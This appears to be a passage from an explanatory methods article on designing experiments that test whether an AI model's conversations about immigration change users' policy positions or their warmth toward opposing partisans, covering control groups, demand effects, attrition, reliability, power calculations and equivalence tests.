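To measure behaviour, the researchers ask Ruth to divide $1 with a Republican voter, then with a Democratic voter, and then with someone whose party she doesn't know. They pay out one of the three divisions at random. If she gave less to the Republican than to the person whose party she doesn't know, that would suggest hostility to Republicans and not just loyalty to Democrats.

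### Two control groups

The houseplant group shows what would have happened without any political conversation. But its members haven't spent ten minutes thinking about immigration, and doing so could change how people feel about Republicans whatever the assistant says.

The second control group therefore discusses immigration too. Its chatbot should explain how the immigration system works without praising or disputing anyone's view, unlike Walter's control chatbot, which validated participants' opinions. The evaluator would still have to read some transcripts and ask participants whether the chatbot took a side, because people often take neutral replies as approval.

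Suppose average warmth toward the other party's voters ends up at 30 in the houseplant group and 27 in both immigration groups. Discussing immigration made people 3 points colder, and the assistant did no more harm than a neutral chatbot. An evaluator who compared the assistant only with the houseplant group might have blamed the assistant's arguments for the drop, while one who compared it only with the neutral chatbot would have missed the drop.

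### People who guess what the researcher wants

The evidence on demand effects from survey experiments is fairly reassuring. In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson repeated five earlier designs with more than 12,000 participants and found that telling a random selection of them what the researchers hoped to find did not change the results. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* reports similar tests on 2,254 people, one of which involved an attempt to change attitudes toward a group.

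However, even a modest demand effect could matter when the real effect is small. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) deliberately changed participants' beliefs about what the researchers wanted, to find out how much those beliefs could change the results. Across 11 standard tasks, the bounds averaged 0.13 standard deviations. If warmth ratings have a standard deviation of 20, that is 2.6 points, about half the average effect of the treatments in Voelkel and colleagues' megastudy. Ordinary demand effects are probably smaller, since most researchers don't try to create them.

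A later review, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2026), concludes that good design is normally enough and recommends this kind of bounding when doubts remain. An evaluator could do it by telling a few extra participants that the researchers expect people to feel warmer afterwards. If the hint barely changes their ratings, demand is unlikely to explain a large effect.

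The disguised follow-up helps too, because participants who don't connect it with the conversation have no reason to please the researcher. But real effects can fade, so if warmth has returned to normal after four weeks, the original rise could have been real but brief, or a demand effect. To help distinguish these, the evaluator could send the disguised survey to a random half of participants after two days and to the rest after four weeks. A rise that remained after two days would be hard to explain as a demand effect.

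### People who cheer for their side

An essay from the Hoover Institution argues that people can give the other party a cold rating as a way of cheering for their own, since the rating has no consequences for them. Ruth might give Republicans a 10 the way a football fan boos the visiting team, without wishing them harm.

On factual questions, researchers can pay for correct answers, which usually brings Democrats' and Republicans' answers somewhat closer together. This won't work for a feeling thermometer, because there is no correct answer to how warmly Ruth feels. Researchers could instead let her express her disapproval first, by having her rate Republican politicians before Republican voters. Similar techniques have had mixed results on factual questions, but this one takes only a few seconds.

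Asking participants to divide money is a better check, because cheering then costs something. If an assistant makes people rate Republican voters more coldly and also give them less money, cheering is an unlikely explanation. Cheering that is equally common in every experimental group won't bias the comparison, but an argument about immigration could introduce bias by making the people who read it more eager to cheer.

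### A test of the thermometer

Tyler and Iyengar (2023), in *Testing the Robustness of the ANES Feeling Thermometer Indicators of Affective Polarization*, asked whether the best-known series of warmth ratings, from the American National Election Studies (ANES), exaggerates Americans' hostility. The ANES asks people about politics for about two hours in total, which might attract unusually committed partisans, so they compared it with the General Social Survey, which asks much less about politics.

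The ANES contained more strong partisans than the other survey. But when Tyler and Iyengar gave it the same mix of strong and weak partisans, the growth in affective polarization since 1978 shrank by only about 5.5%. They also compared people from both surveys who had answered the same ANES questions about the presidential candidates. Strong partisans gave similar ratings in both, and so did weaker partisans.

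The way people took the survey mattered more. In 2012 and 2016, affective polarization was 8 to 9 points higher among people who answered online than among those who spoke to an interviewer in person. Correcting for the switch to online surveys reduced the estimated increase between 1980 and 2020 from 27.1 to 18.9 points. Nobody knows which answers are more accurate, since people may exaggerate their hostility online or hide it from an interviewer.

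An evaluator should ask the questions in the same way every time. Switching from in-person interviews beforehand to an online survey afterwards could change people's answers more than most chatbots do. Having the assistant ask the final questions might also change the answers, because people may be more polite to it than to a survey form.

### Ratings that can't go any lower

The share of partisans who rated the other party at 0 rose from 8% in 2000 to 40% in 2020, according to Tyler and Iyengar. People at 0 can become more hostile, but their ratings can't go any lower. If 40% of participants start at 0 and an assistant lowers everyone else's ratings by 5 points, the average falls by only 3 points. This is a serious limitation for a safety evaluation because it hides harm among the most hostile users.

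People already at 0 on the thermometer may still have room to show greater hostility in trait ratings and money games. The evaluator should also report how many people are at 0, and can register an analysis of ranks, which depends less on the shape of the distribution but can't reveal a change that the thermometer didn't record. When Lira Luttges and colleagues repeated their main comparisons with ranks, only one changed in significance. The small effect remaining at the one-week follow-up was significant only with ranks.

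### Asking the same question twice

Comparing Ruth's answer with her own earlier one largely corrects for differences in how people use the scale. However, she may remember her earlier answer and repeat it to seem consistent.

Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, found no sign that asking people the question beforehand biased results. A much larger test by Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, found that it did. They ran six well-known experiments on 13,163 Americans and randomly varied whether people answered the question beforehand. Asking beforehand shrank the effects by an average of 20% (95% confidence interval 11.5% to 28.5%). It also roughly halved the standard errors, which measure how much an estimate would typically vary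 from sample to sample.

Asking about warmth both before and after usually makes the estimate more accurate, despite the bias it adds. Suppose the true effect on warmth is 4 points, and asking only afterwards gives a standard error of 2. Asking both times would give an average estimate of 3.2 with a standard error of 1. The typical error, counting both bias and chance, would fall from 2 points to about 1.3. In a huge experiment, where the standard error from asking only afterwards was already 0.4, the 0.8 points of bias would matter more than the gain in precision.

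Putting more questions between the two measurements doesn't seem to help. Jordan and colleagues found that effects shrank slightly as the distance grew. People also seem to remember their own answers poorly. Half of the participants whose answers had changed reported that their view had stayed the same.

Asking participants the same questions before and after they use the assistant may shrink the measured effects, because people who remember their first answers may repeat them. In an evaluation with two outcomes, one effect may shrink more than the other. For example, a participant may remember her stance on immigration better than the number she used to rate Republicans, in which case the effect on position would shrink more. The evaluator could check for this by skipping the earlier questions for a random fifth of participants and comparing both effects in that group with those in the rest.

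### People who drop out

Suppose 500 people have an average warmth of 30, and the 50 most hostile, who average 5, get annoyed with the assistant and quit. The average among those who remain is 32.8, so warmth seems to have risen by almost 3 points even though nobody's feelings have changed.

To prevent this, the evaluator should ask everyone to answer the final questions, including people who abandoned the conversation, and compare dropout across the groups. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 82% of participants returned for the follow-up, and return rates did not differ significantly between the four groups.

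When groups lose different kinds of people, the evaluator can give more weight to those who stayed but resemble those who left. In the one-week follow-up by Lira Luttges and colleagues, people who returned were about five years older on average than people who didn't. Weighting changed the estimated effect on warmth only from 1.03 to 1.10 points. The method can correct only for differences the researchers measured, so it wouldn't help if people left because of something in the conversation that no question covered.

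### How an unreliable question can fake a separation

An assistant could have the same effect on two outcomes and still seem to affect only one. Reliability is the share of the variation in people's answers that reflects real differences between them and not random error. Random error doesn't change the average difference between two groups, but it spreads the answers out. Since Cohen's *d* divides the difference by the spread, it shrinks:

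$$d_{\text{observed}} = d_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}}$$

Suppose the true *d* is 0.20 for both position and warmth. An evaluator measures position with several good questions (combined reliability 0.9) and warmth with one poor question (reliability 0.5). The expected results are 0.19 for position and 0.14 for warmth. With 350 people in each group and no earlier answers to adjust for, results of that size would give *p* = 0.01 for position and *p* = 0.06 for warmth. The evaluator might wrongly conclude that the assistant changes opinions but not feelings.

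More questions are the obvious remedy. If each of $k$ equally good questions has reliability $\rho$, their average has a reliability of

$$\frac{k\rho}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

Combining three questions that each have a reliability of 0.5 gives a measure with a reliability of 0.75, and the expected *d* rises from 0.14 to 0.17. This works only if the questions measure the same thing. The evaluator should report the reliability of both outcomes and also give the effects in points, because random error makes an effect in points less precise but doesn't systematically shrink it.

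### How many people to recruit

For an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each group is

$$n = \frac{15.68\,(1 - r^2)}{d^2}$$

Here $r$ is the correlation between people's answers before and after. The number 15.68 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detecting the effect. The table shows the result for an effect of *d* = 0.10, or 2 points of warmth if the standard deviation is 20.

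| What the evaluator has | People per group |
|---|---|
| No earlier answers | 1,568 |
| Earlier answers with a correlation of 0.71 | 778 |
| Earlier answers with a correlation of 0.8 | 565 |
| A correlation of 0.8, but an effect that shrinks by 20% | 882 |

Lira Luttges and colleagues found the correlation of 0.71 with a single thermometer question. Using several questions together would probably give a higher correlation. Even if asking beforehand shrinks the effect by a fifth, the evaluator needs far fewer people with the earlier answers than without them.

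Detecting effects on both outcomes takes a larger sample than detecting an effect on one. If a study has an 80% chance of detecting each effect and the two are independent, it has only a 64% chance of detecting both. Raising the chance for each to 90% takes about 757 people per group instead of 565. The evaluator also has to allow for dropout. If 18% of people don't return for the follow-up, each group has to start with about 690 people to have 565 left.

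The money game also needs a large sample because participants don't play it beforehand. If gifts vary as much as they did in Walter's dictator game, detecting an effect as large as the megastudy's average would take about 625 people per group.

### Testing whether two effects differ

A significant effect on position and a non-significant effect on warmth do not show that the two effects differ. In the example with 350 people per group, the estimates were 0.19 for position and 0.14 for warmth. If the correlation between the two outcomes is 0.2, the difference of 0.05 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.14 to 0.24, so the evaluator has no good evidence that the assistant affected one outcome more than the other.

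Lira Luttges and colleagues handled a similar case well. Among people who talked with an outgroup chatbot, those who found it more informative warmed more (*p* < 0.001), while the link between warming and how empathetic they found it fell just short of significance (*p* = 0.06). They tested the difference between the two coefficients and reported that it was not significant (*p* = 0.29), so the results don't show that information mattered more than empathy.

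To compare effects on position and warmth, the evaluator can estimate both at once:

$$P_i = a_P + \beta_P T_i + c_P P_{i0} + e_{Pi}$$

$$W_i = a_W + \beta_W T_i + c_W W_{i0} + e_{Wi}$$

$P_i$ and $W_i$ are person $i$'s position and warmth after the conversation, in standard deviations, and $P_{i0}$ and $W_{i0}$ are the same measures beforehand. $T_i$ is 1 for people who talked with the assistant and 0 for the control group, so $\beta_P$ and $\beta_W$ are the effects on position and warmth. The remaining terms are constants and random differences between people. This method, called seemingly unrelated regression, accounts for both answers coming from the same people. Jordan and colleagues used it to compare effects between their two survey designs.

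The evaluator can then test whether both effects are zero, to see if the assistant changed either outcome, and whether $\beta_P = \beta_W$, to see if it changed one more than the other. For the second test, positive numbers should mean movement toward the other side on both outcomes. Unequal reliability can still distort the comparison. Dividing each effect by the square root of its outcome's reliability corrects for this, though the reliabilities are also estimates.

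### Showing that something did not change

The claim that only a user's position changed implies that their warmth toward the outgroup did not. A non-significant change in warmth isn't enough to support this. The evaluator has to use an equivalence test to show that any change was too small to matter.

The evaluator first decides what counts as too small, for example anything between −3 and +3 points. If the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within those bounds, the result supports "no meaningful change" at the 5% level. (The interval is 90% because the procedure consists of two one-sided tests, one against each bound, at 5% each.)

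| Estimated effect on warmth | Standard error | 90% confidence interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | −1.1 to 2.1 | No meaningful change |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | −3.6 to 4.6 | Inconclusive |

The estimates are identical and neither differs significantly from zero, but the evaluator can learn much only from the more precise one. With a standard deviation of 20 and a correlation of 0.8 between earlier and later answers, a standard error of 1.0 requires about 290 people per group if the analysis adjusts for the earlier answers and 800 if it doesn't.

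Choosing the bounds takes judgment, and 3 points is open to criticism. It is well below the 5-point average in the megastudy, but it equals about five years of the long-term growth in American partisans' hostility. An evaluator studying an assistant that people use every day might choose 1 point, which would require many more participants. The bounds belong in the registration because an evaluator who picks them after seeing the results can make almost any effect look negligible.

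### Reporting the four outcomes

For each outcome, the evaluator can report a change if the 95% confidence interval excludes zero, and no meaningful change if the 90% interval lies within the bounds. The numbers in this table are invented, and the bounds are 3 points for both outcomes.

| Outcome | Position | Warmth toward the other side | How to report it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Changed | Changed | "Positions moved 6 points toward lower immigration, and warmth toward the other party's voters fell by 4." |
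| Only position | Changed | No meaningful change | "Positions moved 6 points toward lower immigration. Any change in warmth was smaller than 3 points." |
| Only warmth | No meaningful change | Changed | "Warmth fell by 4 points. Any change in positions was smaller than 3 points." |
| Neither | No meaningful change | No meaningful change | "Any change in positions or warmth was smaller than 3 points." |

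Many results will fit none of these rows. If positions clearly changed and the effect on warmth was 0.5 with a standard error of 2.5, the evaluator should report that positions changed and that the effect on warmth is unclear. With a large sample, a change can be statistically significant but still within the bounds, and the evaluator should report it as real but small.

Kim and colleagues' agreeing opponent would count as "only warmth" under these rules, because it raised warmth toward the other party and the interval for participants' own positions lies within the bounds. The follow-up interval for warmth also lies within the bounds, so the evaluator could add that any remaining effect on warmth was smaller than 3 points. The researchers did not set these bounds in advance, so this is an illustration rather than a formal test.

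Alongside the averages, the report should give the intervals, warmth toward participants' own side, the money game results and the follow-up results. The share of people in each group who became at least 10 points colder would also be useful. Some people in the houseplant group will do so by chance, but a clearly higher share among the assistant's users would be worrying even if the average had hardly changed. The report should also label results from American partisans as such.

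### Cost and priming

Asking people beforehand saves money, even though all these questions make the survey longer. At a hypothetical $12 an hour, three extra minutes cost 60 cents per person, or about $1,600 for three groups of 882. Without the earlier answers, the experiment would need 1,568 people per group, or about 2,060 more in total. At 15 minutes each, those additional people would cost about $6,200.

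Extra questions after the conversation are harder to justify on cost alone, and tired participants answer carelessly. An evaluator with a very small budget should keep three questions, one about the participant's position and one about each party's voters, and ask them before and after the conversation. These are enough to tell the four outcomes apart, though less reliably.

The other objection is that political questions remind people of their party and so make them more hostile. Tyler and Iyengar tested this in May 2022 with 1,000 Americans. Half answered about 40 political questions and half answered questions about things like phones and food, then everyone rated the two parties. Affective polarization was 2.7 points lower after the political survey (standard error 3.0, 95% confidence interval about −8.6 to 3.2), so a large increase is unlikely, but an increase of 2 or 3 points remains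 possible. Both groups had also stated their party about seven minutes before the ratings, so even the group asked about phones and food had been reminded of it.

Priming of this size matters less in a randomized evaluation than in a national survey, because every group answers the same questions. It would bias the comparison only if people who had just thought about their party reacted differently to the assistant, for instance by resisting its arguments more. Tyler and Iyengar's experiment could not detect that, but the evaluator could check for it using the random fifth of participants who skip the earlier questions.
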